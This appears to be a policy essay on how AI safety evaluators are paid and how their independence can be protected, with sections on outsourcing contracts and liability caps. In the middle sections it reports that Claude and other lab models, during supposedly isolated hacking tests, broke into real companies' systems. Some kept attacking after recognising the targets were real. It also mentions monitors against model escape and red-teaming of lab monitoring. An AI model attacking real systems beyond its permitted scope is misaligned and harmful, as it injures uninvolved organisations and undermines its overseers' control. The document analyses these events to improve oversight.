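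Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. The difference between the teams predicted later downgrades, so the surveillance team had better information than the published ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charges issuers and one that charges investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

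In 2003, however, Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested whether credit rating agencies delayed downgrades to please the bond issuers paying them. They found that concern for reputation mattered more than the conflict of interest. Charging issuers also avoids a problem with the older practice of selling ratings to investors, who can share them with others who haven't paid.

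These findings are compatible. An agency that rates the ordinary bonds of thousands of companies loses little income if one of them leaves, and a default will eventually expose a bad rating. Complex mortgage securities came from a smaller group of banks that brought the agencies a lot of business, and faults in the securities were hard to see until the whole market fell. Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage case because it has few customers, large contracts and mistakes that may stay hidden for a long time.

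### How evaluators get their money now

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now and has admitted that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but that neither exists yet. Paying directly is a reasonable way to start quickly, but a billion-dollar arrangement may be hard to replace once a large staff depends on it.

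METR doesn't charge for evaluations. It relies mainly on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds, with some support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from one collaborative funding initiative. Its *Updates* page records $71 million in commitments for six months of 2026.

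METR's *Why donate?* states that METR can't accept donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. Without this rule, a lab's wealthy staff could fund the organization that judges their employer. The rule as stated there doesn't cover outside investors, who may also gain from a favorable report.

Transluce and its staff take no payment for their pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. An evaluator needs this support to work on a lab's premises, but it is worth much less than a fee that covers salaries.

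### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture's fee may be a smaller problem than the rest of its business with Anthropic. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation agreement, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a business group to sell services built around Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. The companies also planned a joint product to help technology executives adopt Claude Code, and services for banks, hospitals and governments. They were to invest together in a centre for designing more products and services.

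Suppose Accenture's evaluators find that Claude sometimes hides its mistakes when it processes loan applications. Publishing this would embarrass Anthropic and make it harder for Accenture's consultants to sell Claude to banks. Even evaluators whose fee was guaranteed would know that the finding could reduce their colleagues' sales.

If Claude loses money for Accenture's clients, they will blame Accenture, so it has a reason to want such faults fixed. Its commercial ties could therefore make it a diligent private tester, but they give it much less reason to tell the public what it found, especially if Anthropic promises a repair in the next version.

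On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation agreement, more than 100 people published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that labs shouldn't own or govern their embedded evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture fails the condition about other business. The letter doesn't rule out an ordinary fee from the lab, so its signatories could accept a paid evaluator that had no products to sell with Anthropic.

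Choosing another large firm might not help. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before its Anthropic one. Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026) describes an expanded alliance with PwC, one of the biggest accounting firms, which is giving its staff Claude tools and using Claude in client work. A strict ban on other business could exclude many of the firms large enough to run a company-wide audit.

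### What an unpaid evaluator still needs

An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the lab for access. Transluce will write its report on the pilot while OpenAI is deciding how much to show Transluce in the fuller assessment planned for 2027. This gives Transluce a reason to be tactful, though it may well ignore it.

Access also helps a nonprofit raise money. Donors give to an evaluator partly because it can investigate things that other researchers can't. If a lab shut METR out, METR would lose evidence immediately and perhaps some donations later.

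Free use of models creates a similar dependence. METR says that labs give it "significant free tokens" for their models, and that it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing them would disrupt more than its work on one lab. METR could use donations to buy access to public models, but it can't buy access to a model that a lab hasn't released.

Gyges objects to METR partly because of personal ties, which would remain even if evaluators paid for everything. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that nobody evaluate a company in which they or a close relative hold shares. That rule is easy to enforce, but it wouldn't cover an evaluator whose closest friend runs the team under review, or one who hopes to work at the lab next year.

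People can also lean towards a friend's view without meaning to. The evidence from Gujarat is only modestly reassuring. Auditors there reported more honestly when the rules changed, but they spent about three days a year at each plant, whereas an embedded evaluator may eat lunch with a lab's staff for months.

Donations can bias findings in the opposite direction from lab payments. People who give to METR because they fear a loss of control over AI may be more interested in an alarming report than a reassuring one. METR has a variety of donors, which reduces the influence of any one of them, and it has agreed with Anthropic that some risks were low. Still, an evaluator funded by worried people should publish its methods for the same reason as one funded by a lab.

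### Separating payment from choice

Reformers have proposed several ways to loosen the lab's hold on its evaluator. Each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A compulsory levy paid into a common pool | The lab can't withhold an evaluator's fee | The lab may still choose the evaluator |
| Assignment by a third party | The lab can't shop for a lenient evaluator | The lab still controls access |
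| Payment by milestone | The evaluator earns the same for good and bad news | It may still want the next contract |
| A ban on other business | The evaluator has no other sales to protect | It still wants fees, access and good relations |

Kalkar and colleagues propose combining most of these. A law would require companies to pay in advance, on a sliding scale, into a fund that neither they nor the evaluators controlled. The fund's administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, and would keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. This reserve could pay for checks like the repeat visits in Gujarat.

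Precedents in auditing and drug regulation show that a government can make an industry pay for oversight, but they don't show that it can run a pool that buys the tests that oversight relies on. US listed companies pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees auditors, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, but they also pay for the trials that the FDA reviews.

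The levy has to be compulsory. If one lab contributes half of a $100 million voluntary pool, the administrator knows that a harsh report could cost the pool $50 million. The lab then has almost as much influence over the pool as it would have over its own contractor.

A third party can assign evaluators without a pool. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. Under a similar rule for AI, the lab would still pay but would no longer choose its evaluator. Random selection alone won't work in such a small field, because a virologist might be assigned to test hacking skills. The third party would first have to find qualified evaluators without serious conflicts of interest, then choose among them by rotation or competitive bids. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a lab could object to an evaluator's qualifications or conflicts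 but couldn't name the replacement.

Labs can adopt payment by milestone now. For a $900,000 assessment, a lab might pay the evaluator $300,000 each time it completes one of three steps, which are collecting the data, delivering evidence that others can inspect, and submitting its report. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment depend on whether qualified people followed the agreed plan or justified any changes to it. The evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

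In 2008, rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings upfront, so that an agency could keep its fee even if the bank disliked the result. But the bank could still choose another agency next time. Milestone payments to AI evaluators have the same weakness. Unless a third party assigns the evaluator, they mainly stop a developer from withholding the fee because it dislikes the findings.

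A ban on evaluators selling other services needs careful wording. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues would similarly stop evaluators from selling labs advice or repairs. That rule would miss much of Accenture's conflict, because Accenture mostly sells Claude services to companies other than Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum's wording, "other significant commercial business", would cover it. If that wording excluded too many large firms, a regulator could let those firms supply secure offices and administration while evaluators without such ties chose the tests and wrote the conclusions.

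Anthropic could give up some control over its evaluators without waiting for a law. When Meta set up its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions about users' posts, it put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone ends one early. The board isn't fully independent, because Meta still decides whether to add more money. Anthropic could put several years of its evaluation budget into a similar trust and let the trustees choose the evaluators. Accenture could then bid for the work, and the trustees could decide whether its Claude business should disqualify it.

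## Dependence on evaluators, accidents during testing and who answers for them

Even if independent trustees chose and paid Anthropic's evaluators, the evaluators would still need Anthropic to give them access. Outsourcing clients usually worry about the opposite problem, becoming locked in to a supplier. For AI labs, only part of that worry is well supported so far.

### Whether labs could manage without evaluators

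A manufacturer that outsources its accounts payable usually loses the staff who knew how to run them. Frontier labs still have their own testers. Anthropic has run its own cybersecurity tests since February 2025, and it uses outside partners to get a wider variety of test environments than it could build alone. Labs' written policies also let them decide when outside testing is worthwhile. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising it "when available and feasible".

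Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, after finding signs of accidents in an outside firm's test environment, and had resumed the external ones by 31 August. While it had no outside cybersecurity testers, it built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It could not have done this in under six weeks if it had lost the ability to test its own models.

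Anthropic still had the skill to supervise its providers but wasn't using it enough. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test records, after the tests had finished.

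The evidence that labs have too few providers is much stronger. Irregular, a cybersecurity specialist, tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and all four had accidents in its test environments. METR is in similar demand. In autumn 2026, according to METR's list of its work, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, reviewed two parts of an Anthropic risk report, and helped attack OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks. It was also finishing its study of Anthropic's research speed and had agreed to investigate Anthropic's testing accidents. If METR had to stop working, two leading labs would lose much of their outside scrutiny at once.

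Difficulty replacing an evaluator is mostly a risk for now, but it could become a real problem as embedded evaluators learn things about a lab that a replacement wouldn't know. METR found one flaw in Anthropic's monitoring that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems. Suppose a new team of six needs three months to learn those systems, and each person costs $300,000 a year. The lab could easily afford the $450,000 it would spend before the team found anything, but the delay would matter more because the lab might release a model in the meantime.

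Legal deadlines could also make it harder for a lab to change evaluators. Once Illinois starts requiring yearly audits in 2028, a lab that falls out with its auditor in November may struggle to find another in time. In ordinary outsourcing, this would let the provider raise its price. An evaluator could use that leverage to refuse an unjustified redaction, so a little lock-in might benefit the public.

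### What METR accepted in return for access

The terms of METR's exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 show what an evaluator may accept to get access to unreleased models.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies received a draft of the industry-wide public report a week before publication, but they couldn't veto it. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which some of its reports needed company approval.

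Each company could also leave METR's exercise silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. Suppose six companies had joined and the two with the worst monitoring had dropped out. The public report would have described only the other four, and readers would have thought the industry was safer than it was. There is no sign that any company dropped out, but readers couldn't have known if one had. Outsourcing contracts protect the client by stopping the provider from leaving during a dispute, whereas METR's exercise let the client leave, which would have harmed the public.

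METR noted redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to them. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is ordinary caution. Avoiding comparisons probably kept more useful information from readers, since a legislator might reasonably want to know which of the four companies was supervising its AI agents worst. METR stands by its conclusions, and it disclosed these compromises itself, so readers can at least allow for them.

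### One test environment and four labs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar accidents two days later, and it eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

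The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises in practice environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
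- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered.
- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April.

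In August, while collecting records for METR's investigation, Anthropic found a set of tests that its first search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore helped uncover an incident before METR reached any conclusions.

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on 29 July. Meta confirmed one in early August, and an Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Google had known about the break-ins since the end of July but had not thought it necessary to disclose them publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google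 says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

By late July, Irregular had told the relevant labs that its tests had gone wrong. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm waited to publish until its customers had commented, "out of respect for their respective processes". That is normal for a contractor, and Irregular says the affected parties had been notified. But as a result, the public learned about a shared fault one lab at a time, over seven weeks.

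### Who controlled what

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has described the contract between them in its account of the accidents. An ordinary outsourcing agreement would have divided the work roughly as follows.

| What went wrong | Who controlled it | Contract term that would have applied |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment had an open internet connection | Irregular, which built the environment | A specification of network access, and a test that the client must approve before work starts |
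| The instructions wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on targets | Anthropic, which wrote them | The client's duty to supply accurate instructions |
| A fictional company shared a name with a real one | Irregular, which chose the name | The provider's duty to take reasonable care |
| The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards | Anthropic, which supplied them | Extra security conditions for dangerous material |
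| Nobody noticed for months | Both, since either could have reviewed the records | A monitoring duty with a named person responsible |
| Some models continued after seeing signs that the targets were real | Anthropic, which trained them | Probably none, since accounts payable clients don't supply software that may attack strangers |

The companies' explanations for the open connection don't quite agree. Anthropic called it a misconfiguration but also blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. OpenAI (2026) described a misconfiguration in tests that were supposed to be isolated. Irregular traced the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic described three. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the labs and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures for tests that typically had internet access.

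If that source is right, the two sides may never have agreed on a specification, so Irregular may not have broken one. Outsourcing clients call this unclear scope, though for them it usually leads to a dispute over price. A line in the statement of work and a connection test before the first run could have prevented these accidents with little effort. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and agree on it with the customer.

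Irregular also says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. There's no evidence that the short deadline caused the fault, but a contract that rewards fast delivery and doesn't measure containment gives a provider little reason to spend a few hours checking connections.

The accidents were hard to spot. Irregular says they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in, and the records of any hacking test look suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute was much quicker to catch a similar problem in its own tests, where it had deliberately switched internet access on. Those tests began on 25 July, and the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff contained the activity within about an hour.

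Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic who at either company had been responsible for reviewing the network records. Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that Anthropic hadn't answered. The question would have been easy to answer if a contract had named someone.

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed Mythos 5's test with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. This makes Irregular's share of the responsibility smaller than it first appeared, because although Irregular could have closed the connection, only Anthropic could have trained the model to stop.

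Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to accept new conditions. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and the evaluator must verify this before each evaluation. The evaluator should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and check that the exercise can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task may look for targets elsewhere. The instructions must state which systems the model may attack, and a live monitor must end any run in which the model goes beyond those systems.

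All of these would work as contract terms because the lab can check them without judging the evaluator's conclusions. Anthropic says it follows the same rules in its own tests.

### Break-ins at METR

Evaluators can also be attacked. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the spring. In March, someone stole a key that gave METR access to public models, after a researcher left it on a poorly protected personal server. The thief used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits.

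The developer had given METR those credits for free, which METR says is partly why it took so long to notice. A company paying for its own usage would probably have questioned the bill. METR was also used to heavy traffic from its evaluations and had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, possibly looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool that could have revealed unpublished data, including some sensitive model outputs that METR had stored in the wrong place. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had used it.

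The losses were small because METR kept its most sensitive keys separate. Someone who stole access to a model without safeguards could do far more damage than someone who ran up a bill. Labs are therefore right to set security standards for evaluators and to demand prompt notice of a break-in. METR has since hired a security lead and plans to hire more security staff, but a specialist firm with ten employees might struggle to do the same. A firm as large as Accenture has an advantage here because it can spread the cost of security over many clients.

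A lab can also reduce the risk by having evaluators work in its offices on its computers. Charnock and colleagues recommend this partly because remote access exposes credentials over the internet. Working on site also makes evaluators more dependent on the lab, which owns their laptops, can log what they do and can end their access the same day. An agreement should limit who at the lab may read those logs, or managers could learn of suspicions before the evaluators have finished investigating.

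### Banks can't outsource responsibility

In June 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued joint guidance on banks' use of outside firms. A bank that hires one remains as responsible for operating safely and obeying the law as if its own staff did the work. If a contractor loses customers' records, the regulator can still act against the bank. The guidance is stricter than the rule for drug trials, under which a sponsor can transfer some of its duties in writing.

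Under the US guidance, a bank should investigate a provider's experience, finances and security before signing a contract, then monitor the provider's work and plan for the contract's end. It should take the most care over providers that support its critical activities. Bank examiners use the guidance to judge how well a bank manages its providers, though it isn't law.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding and has applied since January 2025 to technology services bought by banks, insurers and other financial firms. It also leaves the buyer fully responsible. Some of its duties would have helped the AI labs.

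A contract under DORA must specify whether the provider may subcontract a critical service, and on what conditions. If Accenture hired a small biology firm to run some of its tests, Anthropic would similarly need to know who had access to a model without safeguards.

**Concentration.** Before signing a contract for a critical service, a financial firm has to consider whether it could easily replace the provider. A lab with several cybersecurity testers could pass such a check even if every other lab also used one of them. DORA addresses this kind of shared dependence in finance by letting EU authorities designate some technology providers as critical to the financial system, oversee them directly and fine them daily if they refuse to cooperate. Nobody had a similar duty to notice that four AI labs relied on Irregular.

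**Exit plans.** A financial firm must be able to leave a critical provider without disrupting its business. It might plan to take the work back in-house, but a lab that did this would no longer have outside testing. The lab's plan should instead include a second evaluator that has already passed the lab's security checks and could take over an important test within days.

Anthropic accepts much of the principle that a company remains responsible for work it outsources. When it hired Accenture, it said that the safety of its models remained its own responsibility. After the July incidents, it said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", even though Irregular had built the test environments. This is better than blaming the contractor, but "as if" leaves open who is legally responsible, and the promise covers only the repairs. A bank owes its duty to a regulator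 that can demand records, whereas Casar could only complain that Anthropic had withheld its logs.

Under the bank rule, a client should supervise its provider closely, but in safety testing the lab shouldn't supervise an independent evaluator's judgement. The lab can mostly avoid this conflict by deciding where its model runs and what the model can connect to, while leaving the evaluator to decide which tests to run and what the results mean.

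Some tests have to include something risky to be realistic. Irregular argues that some need internet access because real attackers use it. A lab that refuses internet access may be protecting people outside the test, or it may be making its model look less capable than it is. The evaluator should be free to report such a refusal. A government institute could also set the containment rules, so that a lab couldn't tighten them only for the tests it disliked.

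### Caps on liability

Outsourcing contracts usually cap a provider's liability to its client, often at about a year's fees. For the manufacturer's payables contract, that would be $12 million. Without a cap, a provider would charge more or refuse the work. The manufacturer agreed to the cap and can insure itself against larger losses.

The companies that Claude broke into had not agreed to anything. A liability cap in a contract between a lab and an evaluator doesn't stop an injured outsider from suing either of them. It only limits how much of the cost the lab can pass on to the evaluator.

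Suppose a lab pays an evaluator $900,000 for a series of cybersecurity tests and caps its liability at that fee. Checking every network connection would cost the evaluator $50,000 and cut the chance of a $20 million accident from 1% to 0.1%. The check is well worth doing, because it reduces the expected harm by

0.9% × $20,000,000 = $180,000.

If injured companies always sue the lab, and the lab recovers what it can from the evaluator, the evaluator saves only 0.9% of $900,000, or $8,100, by doing the check, so it has no financial reason to spend $50,000 on it. The lab saves the other $171,900, so it should insist on the check and pay for it if necessary. A fee-based cap can work tolerably well if the lab is liable for the rest and knows enough to ask for the right precautions.

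If only one in five victims finds out what happened and sues, however, the check saves the lab and the evaluator a combined $36,000, which is less than it costs. Neither of the companies Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in. A duty to tell victims promptly may therefore do as much to prevent accidents as a higher cap. It should bind both the lab and the evaluator, so that neither can stay silent while waiting for the other.

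Removing the cap would give evaluators a stronger reason to be careful, but an evaluator can't pay more than its assets and insurance. If a nonprofit has $10 million, a $200 million claim would bankrupt it and leave most of the harm uncompensated. Many small evaluators would probably stop running the riskiest tests, which are also among the most useful.

Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting evaluators from legal liability for testing within the agreed scope. A lab can promise not to sue its evaluator and agree to cover claims that others bring. But the lab and evaluator can't waive the rights of a company that isn't a party to their contract.

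A better rule would make the lab liable to outsiders for any harm its model causes during a test, whoever made the mistake, and require it to carry insurance. The lab could then recover money from the evaluator up to a cap, with no cap if the evaluator had knowingly ignored the agreed precautions. International nuclear treaties similarly make the operator of a plant generally liable for an accident even when a supplier caused it, so victims don't have to work out which contractor was at fault. The treaties also let countries limit the operator's total liability, but it would be unwise to copy that limit when nobody knows how large an AI accident could be.

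Labs could object that they would be paying for other people's carelessness, but this objection is weak when the lab chose the evaluator, approved the test environment and supplied a model without its usual safeguards. It would be stronger if a third party assigned the evaluator, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, because the lab might then have to accept an evaluator whose security it distrusted. The third party should then check the evaluator's security before assigning it, and the common fund that paid for the test could also pay part of the damages.
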